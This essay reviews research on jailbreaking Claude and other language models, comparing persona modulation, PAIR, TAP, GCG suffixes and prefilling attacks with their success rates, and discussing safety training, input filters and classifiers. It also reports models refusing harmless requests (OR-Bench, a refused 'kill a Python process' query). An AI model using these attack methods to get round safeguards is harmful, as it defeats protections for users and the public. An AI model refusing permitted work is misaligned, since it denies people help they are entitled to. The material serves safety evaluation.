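Claude 2 gave harmful replies 61.0% of the time, GPT-4 42.5%, and the 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna 35.9%. One passage in the paper swaps the figures for Claude and Vicuna, but the abstract, the summary table and the category results all give Claude the highest rate. Without the characters, no model gave harmful replies more than 1.4% of the time.

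Claude 2 had a higher rate than GPT-4 in 34 of the 43 categories, including harassment (76% against 2%) and supporting terrorism (73% against 9%). GPT-4 had the higher rate for a few practical crimes, including tax evasion and human trafficking.

Shah and colleagues conclude that Claude 2 was "not especially robust". They also think their result supports the view that suffixes failed on Claude 2 because Vicuna, the main source model, resembled GPT-3.5. Their evidence is much better for the first conclusion than for the second. Persona modulation shows that Claude 2 had a serious weakness, but a model can be vulnerable to role play and still have safety training that protects it against suffixes.

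*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), from the same month, describes another attack that did well against Claude. The attack hides a request inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. It succeeded 62.3% of the time on Claude 1 and 95.4% on GPT-3.5. Rewording the request as well raised the success rate on Claude further, although rewording alone had mostly failed.

### Why PAIR and persona modulation disagree

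The questions in the persona study look harmless. GPT-4 wrote one for the disinformation category about how someone might spread their perspective widely, and one for genocide about the model's thoughts on population control. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such questions don't always capture the intended harm, and explain that GPT-4's safeguards stopped it from writing explicit ones. AdvBench, by contrast, contains explicit requests, such as one for a tutorial on identity theft.

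A question about population control shows little sign of harm, so a model trained to recognize harmful requests has to detect the problem in the character instead. The mild questions also explain the low rates of harmful answers without characters. An ordinary answer to such a question is harmless, so the low rates aren't evidence that the models were refusing.

Many of the categories concern opinions, and a bigoted speech in character counts as a harmful reply. Claude 2's rate of harmful replies was 100% for sexism and xenophobia but 9% for malware and theft. The rate was also substantial in some categories that don't concern opinions, at 49% for illegal hacking and 71% for insider trading.

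The studies also set different standards for success. In PAIR's AdvBench test, an attack succeeded only if GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10, meaning it fully violated the rules and completely answered the request. In the persona study, GPT-4 saw only the reply and the name of the harm category, and decided whether the reply contained any harmful content of that kind.

That is a low bar, but the judge still missed many harmful replies. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, of which 120 were harmful. The judge flagged 66% of those, and 91% of all the replies it flagged were harmful. These rates imply that it also flagged about 8 of the 180 harmless replies, or 4%.

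Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how such errors change a measured rate:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Given the persona judge's error rates, the measured 61% for Claude 2 implies a true rate of about 92%, and GPT-4's 42% implies about 62%. This assumes that the judge had the same error rates on both models, which may not be true. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it makes a different mix of mistakes on each.

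They also cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. But judging errors could explain the whole gap in the persona study only if they differed greatly between the two models. For Claude 2 and GPT-4 to have been equally vulnerable, the judge would have had to catch nearly all of Claude's harmful replies while missing a third of GPT-4's, or wrongly flag about half of Claude's harmless ones. Claude 2 was probably the more vulnerable model in this test.

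The disagreement between the results is larger than it looks because successes were counted differently. The 61% is a share of individual replies, while PAIR counts a request as broken if any of its many attempts succeeds. Under PAIR's counting rule, persona modulation succeeded against Claude 2 in 42 of the 43 categories (98%) and against GPT-4 in 37 (86%). A few of these successes could be judging errors, since one misjudged reply among a category's 45 would be enough to count it as a success. The 1,935 replies also come from only 43 questions, so a different set of questions might have given quite different rates.

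The model that wrote the prompts probably mattered too. Open models wrote PAIR's prompts (Vicuna for the AdvBench test and Mixtral for the 100 requests), while GPT-4 wrote the personas. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 generally failed to write personas. This fits Panfilov and colleagues' later finding that attacks work much better when the attacker is at least as capable as the target. Shah and colleagues suggest that their attack may have been stronger because they could develop it on GPT-4 instead of an open model. Developing on GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation, since PAIR's prompts for GPT-4 never worked on Claude.

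Claude's resistance to well-known role-play prompts is also a weak objection. Anthropic could have trained Claude to reject the prompts people were sharing online, but GPT-4 wrote new ones for each question.

Vicuna was the hardest model to break with personas, which is odd because PAIR had broken the 13-billion-parameter version on all 50 AdvBench requests. Perhaps Vicuna was worse at staying in character, in which case the persona test partly measures how well a model plays a role. That might explain why Claude's rate was higher than Vicuna's, but not why it was higher than GPT-4's.

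The two findings can therefore both be right. Claude 2 usually refused an openly harmful request even when the attacker put it in a story, but it would often say harmful things in character when the question looked innocent.

### HarmBench's common test

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier work on automated attacks. In February 2024 they published HarmBench, which tests attacks and models in the same way. They ran 18 attacks, 15 using text and three using images, on 33 models and defenses.

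The benchmark has 400 text requests. Half are ordinary harmful requests, 100 come with a document that the model needs to answer them, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. The researchers wrote the requests after studying the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and they removed or changed those that many people might make for innocent reasons. They also wanted some requests that a search engine couldn't answer. One researcher tried Google on samples of 20 requests and found enough to answer half of the AdvBench sample but none of the requests that came with a document.

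A version of Llama 2, trained on GPT-4's verdicts, judges all the replies except those on copyright, where a program checks for the protected text. On about 600 replies, the trained judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions and 67% for Llama Guard. The judge counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if the answer contains errors, so the test measures refusal, not ability. Every model could write up to 512 tokens, because Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change success rates by up to 30%.

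The table shows success rates on all 400 requests, using the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. "Human jailbreaks" are prompts that people had shared online.

| Target | Request alone | Transferred GCG | PAIR | Transferred TAP | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.3% | 38.9% | 46.8% | 62.3% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% | 54.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | 18.0% | 35.1% | 31.2% | 12.1% |
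| Claude 1 | 5.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Claude 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.8% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 0.8% |

Two of the "transferred" results come from testing a model with attacks that were developed on it. The researchers built the TAP prompts by attacking GPT-4, and they used Llama 2 7B Chat as one of the four source models for the GCG suffixes. Each model therefore looks worse in those results than it would against attacks built on other models. Running TAP directly on each target gives a fairer comparison. It succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, 39% on Gemini Pro, 9% on Llama 2 7B Chat, 7% on Claude 1 and 2% on Claude 2.

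### Claude 2 and the other closed models

Claude 2 and 2.1 were the hardest closed models to break. Seven of the text attacks could run on closed models, and none succeeded against Claude 2 on more than 4.8% of requests. The highest success rate was 39% against Gemini Pro and 55% against GPT-4. Claude 1's highest was 12%, also well below its competitors'. PAIR succeeded on 19 requests against Claude 2 and 11 against Claude 2.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

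Even Claude 2's 4.8% success rate makes PAIR look more effective than it was. Six of the 19 successes were copyright requests, and Claude 2 reproduced protected text for five of the 100 copyright requests with no attack. PAIR succeeded on only four of the 200 ordinary harmful requests and on nine of the 100 requests that came with a document.

Adding a well-known human-written jailbreak to a request made Claude 2, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro less likely to comply. The drop was clearest in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which complied with about a third of the plain requests but only 2.8% of those with jailbreaks added. The developers had probably trained these models to reject the jailbreaks, whatever request came with them. A low rate in the human-jailbreak column is therefore poor evidence that any of these models, including Claude, is robust in general.

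Claude 2's lead also depends on which attacks the test includes. Mazeika and colleagues left persona modulation out of HarmBench because it didn't fit their kind of request, although it had worked so well against Claude 2. The results also include the effect of any filters in Anthropic's interface.

### Llama 2 Chat, training and size

Llama 2 Chat resisted several attacks nearly as well as Claude 2. The researchers ran it without any filters, so its resistance came from training, and Meta had trained it against several rounds of manual attacks. Training alone can therefore make a model very hard to jailbreak with ordinary English, so a hidden filter isn't needed to explain Claude 2's low jailbreak rates under PAIR and TAP.

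But the Llama 2 Chat results also show how many of a model's weaknesses these attacks can miss. When Mazeika and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model's weights to run GCG on it directly, with a separate suffix for each request, the attack succeeded 33% of the time, compared with only 9% for PAIR. Claude 2 might have had a similar weakness, but nobody outside Anthropic could run that test.

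HarmBench also took only each model's most likely reply, so it doesn't cover attackers who repeat a request until they get a harmful reply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful, close to the 88% the best jailbreak achieved on the same requests in an earlier study. Many of those requests were mild (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the figure would probably be lower on HarmBench. But the result shows that a model can reliably refuse a request on the first try and still comply when it is repeated.

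Training against one attack doesn't necessarily protect against others. Mazeika and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to refuse requests with GCG suffixes, updating the suffixes as the model learned. Direct GCG attacks then succeeded on only 5.5% of requests, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr, a similar model without this training. PAIR still succeeded on 48% of requests and TAP on 61%. Claude 2 resisted both suffixes and PAIR, so its protection was probably broader than a defense against either one alone.

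A model's family predicted its robustness much better than its size did. Mazeika and colleagues used four attacks to compare six families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no link between size and robustness within a family, although earlier research had suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. PAIR succeeded on 9% of requests with the smallest Llama 2 Chat model and 15% with the largest. For the smallest and largest Qwen models, the rates were 50% and 46%. Copyright was the exception, since the largest models reproduced more protected text, probably because the smaller ones hadn't memorized it well enough.

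The most direct evidence that training affects robustness comes from comparing Vicuna with Llama 2 Chat. The version of Vicuna in HarmBench started from the same base model, but its developers trained it on users' conversations with chatbots, without Meta's safety program. PAIR succeeded on 54% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 9% against the Llama 2 Chat model of the same size.

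The size comparison excludes Claude because Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its models. Claude 2 resisted every attack in the table better than Claude 1 did, so robustness also varied within the Claude family.

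## Safety training, input filters and over-refusal

Claude 2's low attack success rates could come from its training, from a filter that blocked harmful requests before they reached the model, or from a tendency to refuse anything sensitive, whether or not it was harmful. More than one of these could be true. For example, training that rewards refusals can easily lead a model to refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics too.

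These explanations imply different patterns of refusal. An input filter checks only the text of a request, so it should block the same text whichever model receives it. A model that refuses too readily should refuse many harmless requests. A model that has learned to recognize harm should refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that resemble them.

### The 2022 red-teaming data

Anthropic was collecting attacks on its own models before it launched Claude. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to find a fault, and gave Anthropic a pair of replies labelled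 to show which was worse.

Anthropic used the pairs to train a preference model, a program that reads a reply and gives it a score, with higher scores for less harmful replies. In the usual form of this method, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person would choose one reply over the other:

chance that A is judged less harmful than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

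If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the workers' choices as well as possible.

The researchers then used the preference model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes 16 replies and the worker sees only the two with the best scores, with no change to the weights.

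On the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the two methods reached about the same harmlessness score. Someone who saw only the replies would have had trouble telling whether Anthropic had changed the model or added a check between it and the user. Outsiders later had the same trouble with Claude 2. The workers rated rejection sampling as harder to attack successfully, but Ganguli and colleagues thought it often resisted attacks by being evasive.

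The data had large gaps. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them repeatedly filled in a template for insults. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech and violence. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Training on such conversations would probably teach a model little about requests encoded in Base64, which were among the attacks that later jailbroke Claude v1.3.

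People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks and rated their success on a five-point scale. Their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

When a request was harmful, the workers often preferred evasive replies, so training on their choices made the model evasive. It refused many controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by replacing the human labels for harm with labels from a model that followed written principles.

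The first stage teaches a model to rewrite its own bad answers. One of the paper's examples is a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers the request. Here it recommends an app, which it has made up.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticize its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It replies that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
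3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. It now advises against the idea and explains why.
4. They repeat the criticism and rewriting, four rounds in all, with a fresh principle each time.
5. They train a new model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage resembles RLHF, but a model makes the choices about harm:

1. The model from the first stage writes two replies to a harmful request.
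2. A separate model reads both, along with one of 16 principles for comparing replies, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better.
3. The researchers record how confident it was. A label might be 80% for one reply and 20% for the other.
4. They train a preference model on these labels and on human judgments of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning as before.

For safety training, Anthropic used 182,831 harmful prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest. It also used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but no human labels of whether replies were harmful or harmless.

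Some parts of the method mattered less than its description suggests. With large models, asking the model to rewrite its answer directly worked nearly as well as asking it to criticize the answer first, and many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness score, but it made the rewritten answers more varied.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also report that the final model was "virtually never evasive". With too much training, however, the model scolded users or added stock reassurances to its answers. The crowdworkers were instructed to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, so the comparison somewhat favored the new method.

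### What is known about Claude's own training

According to the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic trained Claude 2 and its predecessors with both RLHF and Constitutional AI. The company hasn't disclosed how much data it used, which jailbreaks it included or what changed between Claude 1 and Claude 2. The 2022 papers describe research models, and Claude's training may have differed considerably from theirs.

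Wei and colleagues infer that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, citing Anthropic's developer documentation and a paper by Ganguli and colleagues. That paper mentions that Anthropic staff had found "roleplay attacks", in which they asked the RLHF model to act as a malevolent character and it complied. These attacks are not in the released data.

The inference is reasonable because Anthropic knew about the weakness, but Claude's results would look much the same if it had learned only to reject well-known jailbreak prompts.

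The experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B against adversarial suffixes gives a better idea of what such training costs. At each step, they adjusted the model to reduce the sum

loss = −log(1 − p(agreeable opening)) − log p(refusal) + loss on ordinary conversation.

The first term makes the opening that GCG optimizes for less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third keeps the model useful. The finished model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version. This is a small loss for very strong protection against suffixes, but MT-Bench doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless questions on sensitive topics, where a loss would be most likely.

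### Two accounts of the filter

Zou and colleagues suspected a filter on Claude's chat website because the site often produced no text. They wrote that the developer interface had no such filter.

Mazeika and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They found filters in the developer interface itself for both Claude and Gemini but, to the best of their knowledge, none for the GPT models.

| | Zou and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues |
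|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2023 | February 2024 |
| Chat website | Apparent input filter | Not discussed |
| Developer interface | No such filter | Filters that users could not remove |
| Evidence given | Some requests produced no text | None |

Both accounts could be correct, since Anthropic may have added filters to the developer interface in the time between the two studies. They may also refer to different kinds of filter. A filter that returns nothing is easy to notice, but one that changes the request or replaces the reply could look like an ordinary refusal. Neither group explains how it checked the interface.

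The disagreement matters because a measured success rate combines the filter and the model:

measured rate = share of attacks that pass the filter × model's success rate on those that pass.

A measured attack success rate of 2% could mean that the filter passes every attack and the model complies with 2% of them. It could also mean that the filter stops 90% of the attacks and the model complies with 20% of the rest. A tester who sees only that an attack failed can't tell whether the filter or the model stopped it.

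The distinction also affects what an attacker should try next. A filter may miss a request that hides its sensitive words, while a well-trained model may still recognize the request and refuse it. Mazeika and colleagues mostly left filters out of their study because a fair test needs attacks designed for the particular filter. The attacks behind Claude's low scores were therefore not adapted to any filter it may have had.

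Zou and colleagues suggest that the filter may have lowered their success rate on Claude. This is hard to reconcile with their methods. They set Claude's temperature to zero for the main tests, which developers could do but users of the chat site could not. If they ran those tests through the developer interface and it had no filter, then the 2.1% success rate for Claude 2 reflects the model alone. The filter could still explain the trouble they had on the website.

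### What a filter can't explain

The results for Claude Instant provide a better test. In the same study, one suffix worked on 146 requests with Claude Instant but on only seven with Claude 2. If both models had the same input filter, those 146 prompts must have passed it, because Claude Instant gave harmful answers to them. Something other than the filter must then have stopped at least 139 of them (95%) from working on Claude 2.

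The gap between Claude 2 and Claude Instant more likely comes from the models themselves than from a filter on their replies. A shared filter should have caught Claude Instant's harmful answers too. Anthropic might have given Claude 2 a better filter than its cheaper model, but there is no evidence that it did.

Wei and colleagues print a refusal in which Claude v1.3, responding to a request about a Facebook password, declines to "help illegally access someone else's account". A simple blocking filter would give the same message each time or none at all, rather than one that fits the request. This is only one example, from an older model, but it shows that the model itself does at least some of the refusing.

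Zou and colleagues expected input filters to fail. Researchers had tried similar detectors on image classifiers, and attackers had beaten them all by fooling the detector and the classifier together. Most of those attackers could study the detector closely, while Claude's users in 2023 could only guess what its filter detected.

### How often Claude refused harmless requests

In late 2023 a user of the forum Hacker News complained that Claude 2.1 had refused to kill a Python process, programmers' usual term for stopping a running program. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) cite the complaint in *OR-Bench* as an example of over-refusal and set out to measure how common the problem was.

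The researchers needed many harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. They had Mixtral, which has few restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and turn each into five harmless requests on a similar theme. One of the harmless requests asks about legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered. Three other models then voted on whether each request was safe, and the researchers kept about 80,000.

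In a study that used questions designed to make chatbots refuse, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Users would not see these rates in daily life, because they also ask other kinds of questions. The study did not include Claude 2.0, and the 73% may not apply to it, since the two versions had very different results under at least one jailbreak.

A few of the "harmless" requests were probably harmful. The researchers estimate that if 10% of the requests were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That is far too few to explain a 73% refusal rate.

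They also made a harder set of about 1,000 requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. The table gives refusal rates on that set.

| Model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% |
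| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 38.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 12.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% |

The researchers acknowledge that the way they chose these requests inflates the rates, and they recommend the full set as a guide to normal use. A model that already refuses most sensitive questions will refuse nearly all of those that other models also refuse, so the 99.8% adds little information to the 73%.

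When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to refuse borderline requests. Cui and colleagues found a smaller improvement than they had expected from Anthropic's report; the large drop in unnecessary refusals came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had also tried Claude 3 Opus as one of the models that vote on whether a request is safe, but dropped it because it was too cautious.

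This can be consistent with the Constitutional AI research, in which the trained model was almost never evasive. Bai and colleagues looked at replies to harmful prompts, where a good refusal gives its reasons, whereas OR-Bench counts refusals of harmless prompts, which are wrong even when the model explains them politely.

### How much robustness over-refusal bought

A low attack success rate can come from good judgment or from a low threshold for refusing. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 10. If it refuses at 7 and above, it might stop 60 of 100 jailbreaks and turn away five of 100 harmless questions. If it refuses at 3 and above, it might stop 95 jailbreaks but turn away 60 harmless questions. A model with better judgment might stop 95 jailbreaks and turn away only five harmless questions. The last two cases have the same attack success rate, so distinguishing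 them requires measuring refusals of harmless questions as well.

Most models of the period seem to have made a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Across the 32 models in OR-Bench, the rankings by refusals of harmful and of harmless requests had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused far fewer harmless requests than the first, but the last one refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

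The researchers also changed the refusal threshold directly by adding a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35% more of the harmful requests and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large had a better trade-off, refusing 20% more of the harmful requests and 10% more of the harmless ones. So a developer can make a model safer by accepting more over-refusal, but how much more depends on the model.

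These tests used plain harmful requests, so they did not measure resistance to jailbreaks. HarmBench allows a rough comparison because it tested several of the same models. Claude 2.1 and the Llama 2 models, which refused the most harmless requests, were also the hardest to break with PAIR. This pattern did not hold within the Llama 2 family, where the 70-billion-parameter model refused more harmless requests than the smallest one but PAIR succeeded against it more often. Gemini Pro refused far fewer harmless requests than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but PAIR succeeded against it less often.

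Wei and colleagues asked Claude v1.3 one harmless question in 29 prompt formats, and it failed to answer correctly in six. GPT-4 failed in one of 30. This suggests that some of Claude's resistance came from rejecting the format. But 12 of the attacks got no harmful answer from Claude, and in nine of those formats it still answered the harmless question, so in those nine it was reacting to what the request asked for.

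A wrong answer isn't always a refusal, though. In Base64, Claude failed the harmless question but complied with 38% of the harmful requests, so the failure seems unlikely to reflect excessive caution.

The change from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to a natural experiment on whether over-refusal protects a model from jailbreaks. The refusal rate on hard harmless requests fell from 91% to 44%. In Huang and colleagues' larger test, Sonnet resisted familiar codes somewhat better than Opus did and newly invented ones somewhat worse, whereas jailbreaks should have become much easier if Opus's caution had been protecting it.

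The two models differ in many other ways, and encoded requests may be a poor test of caution, because caution has no effect when a model fails to recognize a request as sensitive. Over-refusal probably helped Claude 2.1 more against openly harmful requests in plain English, such as those in PAIR. No study measured both attack success and refusals of harmless requests on the same Claude models while changing only the refusal threshold, so how much it helped is unknown.

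### Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025, Anthropic returned to filters with a more elaborate design called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that check both the request and the reply, and they can stop a reply while Claude is still writing it. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The forbidden content mainly concerned chemical weapons and similar dangers.

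This time Anthropic published results with and without the classifiers, a comparison that outsiders could not make in 2023. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A tester who could see only the protected system might easily have credited the model itself with the low rate.

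The filters caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than Claude 2.1's caution seems to have caused. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, but computing costs rose by 23.7%. The early version that withstood thousands of hours of attacks was far stricter.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the lighter version in a challenge with eight levels, and within about a week four people had passed them all. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

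Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into regular use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were not designed for most of the requests in the 2023 studies, such as those for phishing emails, identity theft or hateful speeches. Claude still depended mainly on its training to handle those requests.

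## Attacks that write the first words of Claude's reply

Role play, suffixes and PAIR all had to get Claude to start a harmful answer itself. Anthropic's developer interface offered a more direct method called prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of Claude's reply and Claude continues as if it had generated them.

A developer sends Claude a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. If the last message is the assistant's, Claude's reply continues from the end of that message, according to Anthropic's documentation. An older version of the interface took the conversation as one block of text, and Anthropic says developers could also add a few words there after the marker that opens Claude's turn.

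Prefilling has ordinary uses. When a program needs data in JSON format, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends starting the reply with the format's opening curly bracket so that Claude skips the introduction. Starting with a character's name in brackets helps Claude stay in a role. In the guide's sample, a user asks for Claude's favorite color and the developer begins the reply by picking green, so Claude only has to explain why.

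### How a few words can undo a refusal

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own reply so far. *J-Anchor* (2026) defines a prefilling attack as one that fixes the first k tokens of the reply and leaves the model to choose the rest. If safety training works mainly by making the first token a refusal, prefilling skips the step that the training changed.

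Suppose the school's tutoring program, asked for 17 × 24, begins its reply with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time. After "Sorry" it lets the answer slip in 1% of cases, and after "Sure" it gives the answer in 90%. The pupil's chance of getting the answer is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. If the pupil can type "Sure" at the start of the tutor's reply, the chance is 90%, although the tutor itself is unchanged.

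Prefix injection and GCG are both designed to make the model open its reply with agreement. An attacker who can prefill the reply writes that opening directly, without needing Claude's cooperation or its gradients.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They used 330 harmful requests to compare the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had no safety training. GPT-4 judged the replies.

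The chat models usually opened their refusals the same way. Llama 2 began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 97% with "I am unable". Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers prefilled its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Prefilling a refusal lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85% to 1%. A developer could therefore make a model look safe on this kind of test just by teaching it to open with an apology.

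To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers ran the chat and base models through the same harmful answers, one token at a time. At each position they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q),

where p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. It is zero when the models agree. Suppose that at the first position the chat model gives "Sorry" 98% and "Sure" 2%, while the base model gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence (using natural logarithms) is about 1.09. If, twenty tokens later, the chat model splits its prediction 90% to 10% between two words and the base model splits it 88% to 12%, the divergence is only 0.002. The researchers found this general pattern in both pairs of models, with large differences over the first few tokens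 and much smaller ones afterwards.

They also prefilled the chat models' replies with the beginnings of harmful answers. As they added more tokens, the attack success rate quickly rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods cause this. The example answers people write for training don't begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it writes itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalize it for continuing one.

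The explanation also fits GCG and attacks that sample replies repeatedly until one doesn't start with an apology. But the measurements come from two small open models, so finding out whether Claude's refusals were equally shallow would require testing Claude itself.

### Prefilling Claude

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports those tests. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published it in April 2024 and later added newer models. They used the 50 varied AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had selected, and tried each one up to 100 times, with some randomness in Claude's replies. They counted an attack on a request as successful if GPT-4 scored at least one reply 10 out of 10.

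Their attacks share a handwritten prompt that, following two ideas from Wei and colleagues, requires an agreeable opening and bans the usual words of refusal. They improved the prompt's rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Claude, they put most of the prompt in the system prompt and the rest in the user's message, then added either a prefilled opening or a suffix found on GPT-4.

The table gives attack success rates, with the prompt split in this way.

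| Model | Prompt alone, 1 try | Prefilling alone, 1 try | Prompt and prefilling, 1 try | Prompt and prefilling, 10 tries | Prompt and GPT-4 suffix, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
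| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The 100% success rate against Claude 2.0 came almost entirely from the handwritten jailbreak prompt, although the paper's summary attributes it to the prompt with prefilling. The prompt alone succeeded on 92% of requests, and adding a prefilled opening left the single-try rate at 92%. The GPT-4 suffix didn't measurably help either, with a first-try rate of 90%.

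The position of the prompt mattered a great deal. When all of it was in the user's message, it worked on only 6% of requests. Anthropic presented support for system prompts as new in Claude 2.1, so Claude 2.0 may have had little training in how to treat harmful instructions in a system prompt. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The prompt alone almost never worked on Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, but with a prefilled opening it succeeded on 76% to 98% of requests at the first attempt. Adding the suffix also raised the first-attempt success rate from 0% to 68% on Haiku and from 2% to 70% on Sonnet. A suffix could therefore transfer from GPT-4 to some Claude models, at least as part of a strong prompt.

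### How deep Claude's refusals went

Prefilling alone is the best test of the first-tokens account because the attacker adds no persuasion beyond the opening. On Claude 2.0, a single try got a reply with the top score on 30% of requests. The first words clearly mattered, but an agreeable opening usually wasn't enough.

A rule-based judge, which looks for stock refusal phrases, counted 70% of the same attempts as successes. So about 40% of the replies probably contained no standard refusal but were too vague, incomplete or harmless for GPT-4 to give them the top score.

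Repeated attempts also helped less than they would have if every request were equally easy to break. Ten independent tries with a 30% chance each would succeed at least once in

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of cases. The measured rate was 68%, so Claude 2.0 must have resisted some requests much more consistently than others. Its safety training seems to have reached past the opening words for at least part of the test set. The comparison with Llama 2 and Gemma is loose, however, since Qi and colleagues prefilled text from real harmful answers, while the Claude test supplied only a sentence agreeing to the request.

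### The footnote on Claude 2.1

Claude 2.1 was the hardest model in the series to break. Neither the prompt alone nor the GPT-4 suffix ever worked on it. The prompt with prefilling succeeded on 14% of requests at the first attempt and 64% within ten. The paper reports 100% success within 100 attempts, but notes in a footnote that GPT-4 gave multiple false positives on this model.

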